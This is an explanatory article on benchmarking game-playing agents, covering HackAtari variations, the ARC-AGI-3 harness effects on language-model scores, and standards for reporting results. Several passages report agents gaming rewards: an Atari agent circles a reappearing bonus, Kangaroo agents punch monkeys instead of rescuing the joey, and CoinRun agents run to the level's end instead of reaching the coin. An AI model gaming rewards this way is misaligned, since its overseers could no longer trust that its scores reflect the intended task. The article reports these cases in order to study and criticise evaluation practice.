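*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) followed this up with stronger agents and many more people. By then HackAtari had more than 224 variations. The researchers concentrated on changes that should make a game easier, or at least no harder, because an agent that fails at a harder game may simply lack the skill for it. In one version of Freeway, all the cars stand still, so the chicken can just walk across the road.

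They tested several types of agent on 17 games, with one to four variations per game. Most of the agents had trained for 200 million frames under sticky actions, and each played 30 episodes of every version. All of them scored lower overall on the altered versions.

For the human comparison, the team recruited members of the public online. The paper gives the number as 128 in one place and 134 in another. Each person practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes as a test, and then played an altered version for 15 minutes. People's scores rose sharply in 11 of the 15 games and noticeably in two. They fell slightly in Bank Heist and more clearly in Ms. Pac-Man.

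IMPALA did best among the agents that learn from raw images, but it still lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games. Agents that receive a list of objects and their positions were barely affected by new colours, but most still had trouble when the gameplay changed. The best of these, SCoBots, chooses its actions through decision trees. It lost about 20% of its score overall and less than 30% in nine of the 15 games.

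These results support the claim that people adapt to such changes much better than the tested agents do. However, Blüml and colleagues chose variations on which most agents did worse and on which they expected people to do at least as well. The count of 10 of the 15 games therefore probably overstates how often a typical simplification would halve IMPALA's score.

The human players could also learn during the test, while the agents' networks were frozen. People played the altered game last, after up to half an hour of practice, and could adjust during the 15 minutes. However, tiredness may have lowered their scores, especially in Ms. Pac-Man, where most people's scores were already falling before they saw the new maze. In the smaller 2024 study, people had improved on a new Ms. Pac-Man maze, so a result from a handful of players can easily change.

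### What does a drop in score prove?

Blüml and colleagues measure a drop relative to the agent's own score on the original game, after subtracting what random play earns:

change = [(altered − random on altered) − (original − random on original)] / |original − random on original|

In the 2024 results, random play scored −20.1 in lazy-enemy Pong. If it scores about the same in ordinary Pong, PPO's lead over random play fell from 36.1 points in the ordinary game to 7.5 in the lazy-enemy version (−79%), while people's lead rose from 6.4 to 7.9 (+23%). A chart of these changes would make people look far better than PPO because PPO lost a large advantage that people never had. In lazy-enemy Pong, however, their scores were almost the same, at −12.2 for people and −12.6 for PPO.

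A big drop therefore doesn't mean that an agent plays worse than a person. Blüml and colleagues say their measure can't compare the absolute performance of different players, and they found that IMPALA still scored above the usual human reference on average across the altered games. The "intelligence" in their title refers only to the ability to adapt to simplified tasks.

A beginner who scores 22 in Freeway also has more room to improve on an easier version than an agent that already scores 31. This can't explain why an agent gets worse, but it can widen the gap between the agent's change in score and the person's.

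A drop in score proves that the trained network relied on something the researchers changed, but it doesn't always show what. Recolouring the cars in Freeway produces images unlike any the agent has seen, so the score may fall only because the network processes unfamiliar images badly. The lazy enemy test in Pong is more informative because the researchers suspected one particular cue and changed it while leaving the ball alone.

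Agents trained on the altered game serve as a control. In Pong, Ms. Pac-Man and Boxing, they scored about as well as the original agents had on the original game. The learning method could therefore produce agents that handled the change, so the original agents failed because of what their networks had learned from the unaltered game.

In Kangaroo and Donkey Kong, by contrast, even agents trained on the altered versions scored zero, the same as random play. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo has to reach her joey at the top of the screen, but she can also earn points by punching monkeys and collecting fruit. Blüml and colleagues observe that agents favour killing enemies over rescuing the joey, so the original score of 1,838 doesn't show that the agent could reach it. Removing the monkeys takes away that source of points, but PPO trained on this version still never learned to reach the joey,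 so a shortcut learned in the original game can't be the whole explanation for its failure.

An agent's original score is still accurate if the agent scores lower on an altered game. The PPO agent averaged 16.0 in ordinary Pong, and anyone who needs an agent for exactly that game can use it. The score is misleading when people use it to predict how the agent would do against another opponent.

Passing a test on altered games is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the changes may not affect the cue the agent depends on. Blüml and colleagues expect that agents may eventually become fitted to HackAtari's variations. Even a large supply of new levels may not help. In CoinRun, a game that generates a different level each time, agents were supposed to collect a coin at the end of the level but learned to run to the end instead. Researchers have to move the coin to tell the two behaviors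 apart.

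## When a language model plays, is the score the model's or the software's?

The Atari agents in those tests were networks trained on the game, so their scores were almost entirely due to the network. A language model plays through software called a harness, and changing how the harness stores the model's memory can triple the score.

### One turn of ARC-AGI-3

Under ARC Prize's standard harness, a turn goes roughly like this:

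1. The game produces a screen of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, or several screens if something moved.
2. The harness converts the screen to text and adds it to the record of earlier turns.
3. The model thinks in private, then writes a reply that ends with an action.
4. The harness sends the action to the game and keeps the reply for later turns, but it deletes the private thinking.

The instructions tell the model only that it is playing a game, that it should win and that its whole reply will carry over to the next turn. Once the message history passes 175,000 characters, the harness deletes the oldest messages. At one character per cell, a screen takes 4,096 characters, so the history holds about 42 screens. By comparison, people needed a median of 163 actions to finish one level of the public game bp35.

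The score depends on completed levels and on the number of actions. If *h* is the human baseline for a level and *a* is the agent's number of actions, then:

level score = min(1.15, (h / a)²)

An unfinished level scores zero. ARC Prize stops the agent after five times the baseline, so the lowest score for a finished level is 4%. The game score is a weighted average in which level 1 has weight 1, level 2 has weight 2 and so on. It can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed:

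game score = min(Σ w × level score / Σ w, Σ w of completed levels / Σ w)

Suppose an agent finishes four levels of a five-level game, each at the maximum of 115%. The weighted average is 10 × 1.15 / 15, or 77%, but the game score is capped at 67% because the completed levels carry only 10 of the 15 units of weight. If the agent also finishes the last level using 19% more actions than the human baseline, that level scores about 71% and the game score rises to 100%, even though the agent didn't match people on that level.

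The formula printed in *ARC-AGI-3* applies the cap before squaring, which would allow a score of 132% for a level. ARC Prize's online documentation gives the maximum as 1.15, or 115%, and *VISTA*, which used the official scoring program, also applies the cap after squaring.

Scores from the benchmark's first weeks need extra care because ARC Prize changed the baseline and the cap and replaced several games with new versions on 14 April 2026, according to its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026). *Workspace Optimization* (2026) quotes early scores of 0.37% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.25% for Claude Opus 4.6. The April edition of *ARC-AGI-3* reverses their order, with 0.50% for Opus and 0.40% for Gemini. Differences this small mean little, because the first level of a six-level game is worth 1/21 of that game's score, and solving one more first level adds about 0.09 percentage points to an average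 over 55 games.

### Two settings that tripled a score

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the official ARC-AGI-3 games, although it had finished Pokémon FireRed. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. Sol could see its past moves and brief notes but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again on every turn. In long games, it could also no longer see its early moves.

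In July 2026, OpenAI tested Sol on the 25 public games with two settings it uses in its own products. One retains the model's private reasoning between turns. The other, compaction, summarises old messages instead of deleting them when the record gets too long. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on these games.

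Both tests used the same model, so the improvement came from the information it could retain. OpenAI doesn't report the number of runs or a separate score for each setting, so we can't tell how much each setting contributed.

ARC Prize had earlier looked for the cause in the models' reasoning. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* draws on 160 replays and reasoning records from the two models, which scored 0.43% and 0.18%. GPT-5.5 kept changing its guess about whether a game was like Tetris, Frogger or Pong, as one would expect from a player that can't see its earlier reasoning. Opus 4.7, by contrast, finished the first level of the game ka59 in 37 actions with a wrong idea of what clicking did, then kept that idea and got stuck on the second level. It isn't clear that better memory would have helped there.

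### The same model at 62.7% and 99.9%

In September 2026, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private set, 55 unpublished games that it uses for official scores. It ran the model with the standard harness and with a provider harness that retains reasoning and uses compaction. It also varied the reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it replies. Costs here are rounded to the nearest $100:

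| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider score | Standard cost | Provider cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

At every effort level, Astra scored higher and cost less with the provider harness than with the standard harness. Even without private reasoning, its score with the provider harness was 34 points higher than its score with the standard harness at maximum effort. The 99.9% result cost about $342 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per attempted game before bonuses.

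With the standard harness, Astra could carry forward only what it wrote down, and it developed a shorthand for its notes. In the game wa30, for example, the note "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west" recorded the turn, Astra's position, that it was carrying nothing, and which way it faced. The standard score therefore depends partly on how well a model takes notes.

#### Why did "none" beat "low"?

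With the standard harness, Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning effort (35.2%) as with low effort (17.5%). ARC Prize doesn't say how many runs each score is based on, so each may come from a single run. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), which also compares harnesses on ARC-AGI-3, averages repeated runs and also lists each run's score.

*Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) provides the best available guide to chance variation. It reports ten runs of Sol with one unchanged harness on the same 20 public games. The scores ranged from 43.4% to 55.4%, with a standard deviation of 4.0 points. Astra's scores at "none" and "low" differ by 17.7 points, more than any two of those ten runs, and they cover more games, which should average out more of the luck. Astra's scores could vary more from run to run than Sol's, but chance alone is unlikely to explain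 the difference.

The harness may be the cause, because it keeps Astra's visible replies but deletes its private reasoning. With effort set to "none", any reasoning has to go in the reply, where Astra can read it on the next turn. With "low", some of it may become private and be deleted. Higher settings might make up for this loss because Astra reasons more on each turn. With the provider harness, which keeps private reasoning, "low" does slightly better than "none". Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but comparing the length of Astra's visible replies at "none" and "low" would be a good start.

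### Why 99.9% against 7.8% was the wrong comparison

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that Astra's 99.9% came from the provider harness and Sol's 7.8% from the standard one. Many people compared the two scores when Astra came out, and the article admits that TNW did too.

With the standard harness, Astra scores 62.7% against 7.8%, so its lead is 55 points instead of 92. The other 37 points come from giving only Astra the better memory. Even without that advantage, Astra's score is eight times as high, which is a very large improvement.

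On the public games, Sol scored 38.3% with the provider harness and 13.3% with the standard harness. On the semi-private games, which are harder, it scored 7.8% with the standard harness.

The 99.9% is also the best score from six settings. TNW reports that a draft OpenAI sent to journalists before the launch gave 98.6%, which matches ARC Prize's result at maximum effort, while the published announcement gave 99.99%. Choosing the best setting adds little here because the six provider scores average 98.3%, but it would matter much more in the standard column.

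### Should every model use the same harness?

ARC Prize argues for a minimal shared harness mainly because a more elaborate one can contain its designers' own solutions. Before the launch, it hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested the harnesses on the other games. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a version of the game tr87 but stayed at 0% on bp35. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that such scores partly measure the human effort behind the harness. Giving every model the same simple interface lets people compare the models more directly.

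OpenAI argues that a test should use the settings that customers get. It trains its models to build on their earlier reasoning, and both ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex retain that reasoning. A test that deletes it is weak evidence of how the model will work in those products.

Unlike the Duke harness, retained reasoning contains no advice about the games, and any developer can turn it on. But ARC Prize's concern about comparisons still applies, because each company designs its own way of managing memory. A gap between two companies' scores could come from their models or from their memory software.

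A shared harness isn't neutral either, since it holds some models back more than others. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports these later results, which ARC Prize released on 4 December:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not reported |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100%, as TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported in November. GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon score almost the same with the provider harness but differ by 20 points with the standard one. The provider scores are now too close to the maximum to rank the best models. The standard scores can still rank them, but the ranking depends heavily on how well each model performs without its private reasoning. ARC Prize now publishes both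 scores with clear labels, so readers can choose the one that fits their question.

### From 13% to 100% without changing the model

Researchers have also built much more elaborate harnesses for this kind of game. These are scores for GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games, several of them collected by Lehmann and Vahdati:

| Harness | Score |
|---|---|
| ARC Prize's standard harness | 13.3% |
| Retained reasoning and compaction | 38.3% |
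| Codex, without changes | 61.1% |
| Twin | 93.3% |
| Schema | 95.4% |
| VISTA | 98.3% |
| Retrodict | 99.9% |
| Tycho | 100% |

Reasoning effort varied, and some of these harnesses use far more computation than others, but most of the range in scores comes from the software around the model.

Schema shows how such a harness can help. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues have the model guess which cells form objects and how each action changes them, then write its guesses as a program. The harness compares the program's predictions with the results of the moves made so far, and the model corrects the mistakes. The agent can then test plans in the program before it acts. Only moves in the real game count toward the score, so these tests don't lower it.

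Part of Schema's result also comes from selection. Zeng and colleagues reran every game that scored below 80% with Sol at maximum effort and kept the higher score.

High scores on the public games are weak evidence because developers can study those games while they build the harness. Tycho's developers, for example, chose among four versions of their agent by testing them on all 25 games. To show how weak this evidence is, ARC Prize released a program that scores 100% on all the public games by replaying a person's moves.

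Some developers also compare a public score with an official one. Strands Agents, for example, compares the 99.95% that Claude Opus 5 scored with the Strands harness to the model's official score of 30.16%. Outside developers can't run the official games, so the two scores almost certainly come from different games as well as different harnesses.

### Can models build harnesses that work on new games?

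Lehmann and Vahdati tested whether harness improvements carry over to unfamiliar games. They had seven models build their own harnesses, two of them at two levels of reasoning effort, which made nine conditions. Each condition had three independent attempts:

1. The model wrote a harness from a nearly empty starting point, then used it to play five practice games.
2. It received its code, moves, scores and costs from those games, and could change anything or leave the harness as it was.
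3. It played the practice games again and had a second chance to revise.

The researchers then tested all three versions from each of the 27 attempts on 25 games, for a total of 2,025 evaluations. Twenty of the games were not used in the revisions.

After two revisions, the average score rose by 8.42 points on the practice games but by only 2.80 on the other 20, from 24.54% to 27.34%. The 95% interval for the smaller gain runs from −1.44 to 7.35, so the revisions may have helped noticeably or not at all. With 27 attempts, the study could reliably detect only average changes of about 6.5 points or more. The difference between the two gains is clearer, at 5.62 points with an interval from 1.78 to 9.77, so the practice games alone would have greatly overstated the improvement.

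Scores for individual harnesses changed a lot in both directions, which the average doesn't show. One of Sol's harnesses went from 29% to 54% in its second revision, after Sol raised its own limit on decisions per game and improved its notes. Another fell from 44% to 22% over two revisions. Sol had replaced retained reasoning and compaction with a short notebook, which helped cut the cost from $31 to $7 per game. Other parts of the code changed too, so the loss of memory may not explain the whole drop, but the result fits OpenAI's experiment well.

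No model ever kept its old harness. Picking the version that did best on the practice games would have raised the gain on the other games to 4.53 points (interval 0.81 to 8.68). Lehmann and Vahdati thought of this rule after seeing the results, so it still needs a fresh test.

They also swapped some harnesses between models. Harnesses built by Sol did not help two weaker models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, so those models were limiting the scores. Sol scored close to zero with harnesses built by Claude Sonnet 5, so in that case the software was the problem. A good score requires both a capable model and a suitable harness, and a harness that works well for one model can be useless to another.

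Stronger models may depend less on human-designed harnesses. Astra scored between 92.6% and 97.6% with its own harnesses after two revisions, while Opus 5 averaged 40% with its own at its higher effort setting. Opus 5 reached 100% on the same games with a harness that people had helped develop.

All of these games were public, so they may have been in some models' training data. Most versions were also tested only once because of the cost. The study used at least $18,000 of computation, and testing every version ten times would have cost about $145,000.

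### Small changes to an Atari harness

Fu and colleagues measured the effect of several harness choices in AtariBench. Every run lasts 30 seconds, and the game restarts immediately if the agent loses its last life. Ordinary tests end at game over, so a player that survives longer also gets more time to score. With the fixed run time, the standard deviation of Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores fell from 36.3 to 13.7 in Demon Attack and from 106.6 to 86.6 in Phoenix.

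Fu and colleagues also didn't want a small change in the instructions to affect the score by changing how long the model survived. When they told Gemini 2.5 Flash that avoiding bombs was its top priority in Phoenix, its average under the old rule rose from 177.9 to 195.4. This is weak evidence, because the 17.5-point rise is smaller than the standard error of 19.5 for the average of that model's 30 ordinary runs. The same instruction seemed to backfire with Gemini 2.5 Pro, as the number of reasoning records that focused on survival fell from 34 to 16 out of 100.

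Thirty seconds is too short to show much long-term planning, but the case for a fixed time doesn't depend on this experiment. Those 30 seconds are probably only 15 on the console, because Fu and colleagues count 30 game frames per second instead of 60.

Two other experiments used four games and ten runs per setting:

- Text feedback: The harness normally adds a short message when the agent scores or loses a life. Without these messages, Gemini 2.5 Flash dropped from 2.3 to 1.5 points in Breakout and from −9.0 to −11.8 in Fishing Derby. It often failed to notice that it had lost the ball and had to press a button to continue. Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no clear difference in any of the games.
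- Action length: Limiting the model to one action at a time, instead of up to ten, raised Gemini 3 Flash's score in Breakout from 3.7 to 4.6. In the other seven combinations of model and game, there was no significant difference.

These effects are small, and one or two of the significant results could be luck, because each experiment included eight comparisons with no correction for multiple comparisons. Ten runs may also have been too few to detect some real effects. In Air Raid, for example, GPT-5.4 Mini averaged 175 points with single actions and 265 with up to five, but its scores varied a lot.

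How the harness stored the game's history had a much clearer effect on how one model played. The standard AtariBench harness gives the model its three latest turns and the three latest turns in which it scored or lost a life. An alternative keeps the full history, which can exceed 100,000 tokens (pieces of text or image). In the second half of its Breakout runs, Gemini 2.5 Flash did nothing on 48.8% of turns with the full history, compared with 0.7% with the short one. Keeping more history made this older model repeat itself, although it helped Sol in ARC-AGI-3.

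None of these choices explains why the language models play Atari badly. Small networks trained on each game ranked first in 14 of the 16 games where Fu and colleagues could include them.

### What can one long run of Pokémon show?

Some of the best-known demonstrations are single playthroughs that viewers can watch online. OpenAI cites Sol's completed game of Pokémon FireRed, played from screen images alone, as a reason to doubt that 2D puzzles were simply too hard for the model. This is a good use of a single run, because pressing random buttons would not finish a long role-playing game, so one success shows that the model and its harness can do it.

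One success is very weak evidence of how often a system can finish a game. It can't rule out a success rate as low as 5% at the usual 95% confidence level, whereas ten successes in ten attempts would rule out anything below about 74%. People are also more likely to publicise a run that succeeds, so the number of failed attempts matters.

The hundreds of battles and decisions in a long run aren't independent tests. The agent carries the same notes and team of Pokémon from one to the next, so an early mistake can affect everything that follows. Some harnesses also change during play. Karten's *Continual Harness* describes one that lets a model save memories, write reusable skills and revise its own instructions. It started without hand-made tools and reached early to middle milestones in Pokémon Red and Emerald. Voyager, a Minecraft agent, similarly saves its skills as code and looks them up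 later. To find out what such a system usually achieves, researchers have to start it again with an empty memory, just as they have to retrain an Atari agent from scratch.

Finishing Pokémon also tests something different from what ARC-AGI-3 tests. A player that loses a battle gives up some money but can train its team and try again without limit, while extra actions usually lower an ARC-AGI-3 score. Pokémon guides are also widely available online, so a model's training data may include many of them.

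Testing on a new game reduces that last problem. Sol also won a randomised daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game that came out after Sol's training data ended. Sol can't have memorised a guide to that challenge, although it may have known a lot about the first Slay the Spire.

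## What must a report contain for its scores to be comparable?

Readers can allow for a long frame skip or a harness that gives the agent a lot of help only if the report mentions it. Researchers have therefore proposed several standards for testing game-playing agents and for what to publish about the tests.

### Six proposals side by side

Machado and colleagues proposed common rules for Atari in 2017. Two years later, Toromanoff and colleagues extended them into SABER, the Standardized Atari Benchmark for general Reinforcement learning. Agarwal and colleagues focused on statistics and did not change the rules of play. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) is a guide to experiments across reinforcement learning, not just in games. In 2025, Castro made six recommendations, mostly about reporting choices that papers tend to omit. ARC Prize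 has a testing policy for the language models it ranks.

| Proposal | What it asks for | What it guards against | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machado and colleagues | Sticky actions, all 18 actions, episodes that last until game over, separate tuning games, averages over the last training episodes | Memorised moves, lucky checkpoints, game-specific help | Time limits, exploits |
| Toromanoff and colleagues (SABER) | Similar rules of play, with almost no time limit and world records as the human reference | Unequal time to score, a weak human reference | Frame skip, chance differences between runs |
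| Agarwal and colleagues | Confidence intervals, interquartile means, performance profiles | Noise from few runs, averages that one game dominates | Rules of play, exploits |
| Patterson and colleagues | Training length that suits the question, methods with every setting specified | Arbitrary stopping points, unequal tuning | Atari's rules of play |
| Castro | Every setting stated, separate tuning games, results for each game | Hidden choices, averages that hide differences | Which settings to use |
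| ARC Prize | Unpublished games, labelled harnesses, public replays and costs | Preparing for the test games, mixing up harnesses | Chance differences between runs |

Some of these proposals fix the test conditions, while others ask researchers to disclose them. Castro says he doesn't mean to prescribe settings. Two papers that follow his advice could therefore use different ones, such as frame skips of 4 and 16. Readers would know about the difference, but they still shouldn't compare the scores.

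The Atari rules barely cover exploits. Machado and colleagues warn that an agent can raise its score by getting stuck in a loop of small rewards, but an agent could do this without breaking any of their rules. ARC Prize publishes a replay of each game a model plays, so outsiders can check what the model did.

### Averaging the last 100 episodes

The central rule in the 2017 proposal is that researchers average an agent's scores over the last 100 training episodes before it reaches each of 10, 50, 100 and 200 million game frames. They don't choose a checkpoint or run a separate test.

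The four averages show how the agent's performance changed during training. In Breakout, for example, they show that DQN got worse after 50 million frames. They also let researchers with little computing power stop at 10 million frames and still have a published score to compare with. Machado and colleagues put their full learning curves online so that others could compare results at any other point.

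To test a finished agent, researchers freeze the network and let it play new episodes, often with fewer random actions. During training, by contrast, the network keeps changing and the agent keeps exploring, so the average score covers many slightly different versions of the agent. The frozen agent doesn't always score higher, because agents that occasionally act at random tend to do better in Atari games than agents that never do.

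The training average is the right measure for an agent that has to perform well while it learns, such as a robot that learns on the job. For an agent that is trained first and then used unchanged, a test of the finished agent is more relevant. Go-Explore is an extreme case because its first phase takes random actions from saved positions, so scores from that phase are almost no indication of how well the final network plays.

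How well the 100-episode rule works also depends on how long episodes last compared with training. A hundred one-minute episodes take 360,000 game frames. That is 0.2% of a 200-million-frame run but 90% of the Atari 100k budget, where the average would include nearly all of training, even the agent's poor early play. Agarwal and colleagues avoided this problem by testing their Atari 100k agents after training.

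Long episodes can also keep an agent from finishing 100 episodes by the 10-million-frame mark. Machado and colleagues stopped each episode after five minutes, so 100 episodes could take at most 1.8 million frames. SABER keeps the 100-episode rule but allows episodes of up to 100 hours. An agent that survives for half an hour each time needs 10.8 million frames to play 100 episodes.

One way to make scores comparable is to average them over a fixed share of training. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) uses the last 10%, which is 20 million frames in every game.

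### How would a complete report look?

Suppose a laboratory announces that its new agent plays Atari at 900% of human level. A complete report of the same invented experiment might contain the following:

| Item | What the report states |
|---|---|
| Main result | Interquartile mean of 113%, with a 95% interval from 98% to 129% |
| Test games | Ten, chosen before training began |
| Runs | Five per game, all counted |
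| Selection rule | Average of the last 100 training episodes, with no choice of checkpoint |
| Experience | 200 million game frames per run (50 million agent steps) |
| Computation | 200 GPU-days for the reported runs and 120 for tuning |
| Tuning | 24 settings tried on five other games, then one setting for all ten test games |
| Frame skip | 4, confirmed by dividing the emulator's frame count by the number of agent steps |
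| Randomness | Sticky actions with a 25% chance of repetition, throughout training |
| Lives and actions | Episodes end only at game over, and the agent may use all 18 actions |
| Time limit | 30 minutes of play, or 108,000 game frames |
| Human reference | The one professional tester from the 2015 DQN study |
| Score in each game | 5%, 20%, 45%, 70%, 95%, 120%, 150%, 210%, 600% and 5,185% |
| Replay checks | The three best episodes and five random ones from each game |

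The laboratory did obtain the 900%, by taking the best checkpoint of the best run in each game and averaging the ten scores. Averaging the last episodes of all five runs instead gives a mean of 650%.

Most of the remaining drop comes from how the report summarises the games. A single game contributes 5,185 of the 6,500 percentage points that were averaged to get that mean. The interquartile mean, which largely excludes this game, is 113%. The agent did worse than the tester in five of the ten games, which readers can see from the list of scores but not from either average.

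In the replays of the game with the highest score, the agent never finishes the level and instead circles a bonus that keeps reappearing. Without this game, the mean falls to 146% and the interquartile mean to 96%. The report should give the results both with and without it, because some readers will want to count the exploit and others won't.

To compare a new agent with a rival, researchers need scores for both from the same games, with the same number of frames, rules of play, selection rule and human reference. Readers also need to know how much computation and tuning each agent received to judge what the new method contributed, though these amounts don't have to be equal.

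Suppose the rival scores 101%, with an interval from 90% to 113%. The intervals overlap, but this doesn't prove the agents are equally good. Agarwal and colleagues recommend calculating an interval for the difference between the scores. They also suggest reporting the probability of improvement, the chance that a random run of one method beats a random run of the other, averaged over the games. This probability measures how often the new agent wins, but not by how much.

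### The same report for a language model

A report on a language model should replace the rows for training frames and frame skip with rows for the harness, the reasoning effort, the tools the model could use, and whether its developers could have seen the games.

ARC Prize's policy covers most of what a report needs for its scores to be comparable. The published settings must list any tools, and ARC Prize doesn't give models web search because that could leak the unpublished games. To guard against harnesses that only work on the public games, it verifies an outside submission to ARC-AGI-3 only if the public and semi-private scores are within 15 percentage points of each other.

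With the standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher on the public games than on the semi-private games. According to the policy, the opposite should happen because the public games are harder.

The main weakness is that each official score comes from a single run. This includes the GPT-6 Astra results, even the odd one in which the model scored higher with no reasoning than with low reasoning effort. In Lehmann and Vahdati's experiment, the scores from ten runs of Sol on 20 games had a standard deviation of 4.0 points. If luck averages out across games, the standard deviation for 55 games would be about 2.4 points. Two single-run scores would then need to differ by about 7 points before chance was an unlikely explanation.

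By that rough standard, the gap between Astra's 62.7% at maximum effort and its 59.3% at the next level down could easily be due to chance. Claude Fable 5.2's lead over GPT-6.2 Astra, 81.2% to 70.3%, is probably real. Other models' scores may vary more or less than Sol's, so ARC Prize could help readers a lot by repeating even one model's test a few times.

Cost is the obvious reason not to repeat runs. Five runs of Astra at maximum effort with the standard harness would have cost about $130,000. ARC Prize's policy caps the cost of a semi-private run at $10,000, but its results for Astra list a cost between $17,300 and $49,800 for each of the 12 combinations of harness and effort. Either the cap has exceptions or ARC Prize no longer applies it.

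### What do Atari papers from 2026 report?

Lintunen and Machado follow most of these recommendations, as expected, since Machado also led the team that wrote the 2017 rules. Their agent, Wayfarer, learns multi-step skills, such as climbing down a ladder, and can choose a whole skill as a single action. They trained it five times per game, for 200 million frames each time, with sticky actions, all 18 actions available and no signal for lost lives. They report 95% intervals, scores for each game and a learning curve for every run.

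Wayfarer's interquartile mean is 65% of the human reference on ten games that are known to be difficult. The separate scores are more informative than this average. Here are the means for four of the games:

| Game | Random play | Human | Rainbow | Wayfarer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 4,753 | 40 | 4,187 |
| Private Eye | 25 | 69,571 | 160 | 34,418 |
| Beam Rider | 364 | 16,927 | 16,930 | 5,077 |
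| Skiing | −17,098 | −4,337 | −14,730 | −29,709 |

Wayfarer does far better than Rainbow in the two games that need long exploration, but much worse in Beam Rider. In Skiing, it does worse than random play.

Rainbow's scores come from a public collection of Google DeepMind runs that followed easier rules. There were no sticky actions, and the agent had a shorter list of buttons and access to information about lives. Lintunen and Machado disclose these differences in an appendix and say they may favour the older agents. If so, Wayfarer's lead in the exploration games is at least as large as it looks, and its shortfall in Beam Rider may be smaller.

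In the same paper, Lintunen and Machado show that the way scores are summarized can change a ranking. When they averaged scores over all of training instead of the last 10%, Rainbow and IQN, another older agent, swapped places.

Pham and colleagues, who disclosed the accidental frame skip of 16, use the interquartile mean and the optimality gap, as Agarwal and colleagues recommend. But their main table reports only one training run per game and compares it with published scores from older systems. They report that OPR beat PPO's published score in 36 of 49 games, which would be very unlikely if each system had an equal chance of winning each game (p = 0.0014). That test can't show whether OPR would win as often if it were retrained.

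In *ANO*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a replacement for PPO's learning rule, using five runs per game and calculating intervals with software published by Agarwal and colleagues. They describe their 40 games as the full Atari benchmark, although the standard suite has about 60. A reader who copies their score into a table for the larger suite would be comparing results from different sets of games.

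These three papers show that a paper can follow one recommendation without following all the others. They are far too few to show how common any of these habits is.

### Who can afford five runs?

Agarwal and colleagues estimated in 2021 that five runs on each of 50 or more Atari games took over 1,000 GPU-days, or about four days per run. A laboratory with ten GPUs would have needed more than three months to test one method this way. Retraining a rival method under the same rules would have taken about as long again, which helps explain why so many papers copy scores from earlier work. Faster hardware has probably reduced these times.

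The people who write the standards also have to compromise because experiments take so much compute. Toromanoff and colleagues used more than four years of GPU time for the SABER study, even though they did only one run for most games.

*Open RL Benchmark* (2024) introduced a public collection of recorded experiments so that researchers can compare a new method with older ones without retraining those. The comparison is only good if the old and new runs followed the same rules, as Wayfarer's comparison with Rainbow shows.

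#### Is Atari-5 good enough?

Aitchison and colleagues chose five Atari games, called Atari-5, to predict an agent's median score on 57 games. Using only these five cuts the compute needed by about 90%. Five runs on each game would take around 100 GPU-days at the 2021 rate. A laboratory with 1,000 GPU-days could instead train about 50 times on each game, which would nearly eliminate the noise from too few runs.

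Extra training runs can't remove the typical error of about 10% that comes from leaving games out of Atari-5. The subset will probably detect a new method that raises the median score on the full set of games by 50%, but if the true gain is 5%, it could easily show a loss.

The subset also relies on new agents behaving like the older methods whose scores were used to choose its games. Wayfarer doesn't, since it is strong in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye but weak in Beam Rider. Atari-5 includes none of those games, so testing on it would miss Wayfarer's biggest gains and one of its clearest failures.

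Atari-5 works well during development and for controlled experiments. Castro used it to test frame skip and stacking, where the goal was to show that a setting matters, not to estimate a score for the whole suite. A paper that claims progress on Atari in general should still report the final agent's scores on all the games, even if each game is run only a few times. If researchers tune their agents on the five games, Atari-5 also loses much of its value, because good scores on those games would no longer predict good scores on the rest.

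### Do benchmarks answer the right question?

*Position* (Jordan, White and colleagues, 2024) argues that better reporting might not be enough. Reliable comparisons usually take too much computation, and even a perfect one would show only that a method works, without explaining why.

To study the first problem, they trained eight standard learning methods on 14 small, classic tasks, repeating each pairing of method and task about 334,000 times, for some 37 million runs in total. They took the results of all these runs as the truth. They then drew small samples from the runs, treated each sample as a separate study, and checked how often its 95% confidence intervals were wrong.

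Jordan and colleagues conclude that, when every task has equal weight, researchers need at least 100 runs per method and task before they can trust the confidence intervals, although one chart caption gives the number as 50. Even with 100 runs, the average interval was 0.15 wide on a scale that mostly runs from 0 to 1, which is too wide to separate methods of similar strength. Many well-known papers used one to five runs, and Jordan and colleagues estimate that reliable intervals would require 20 to 50 times as much computation.

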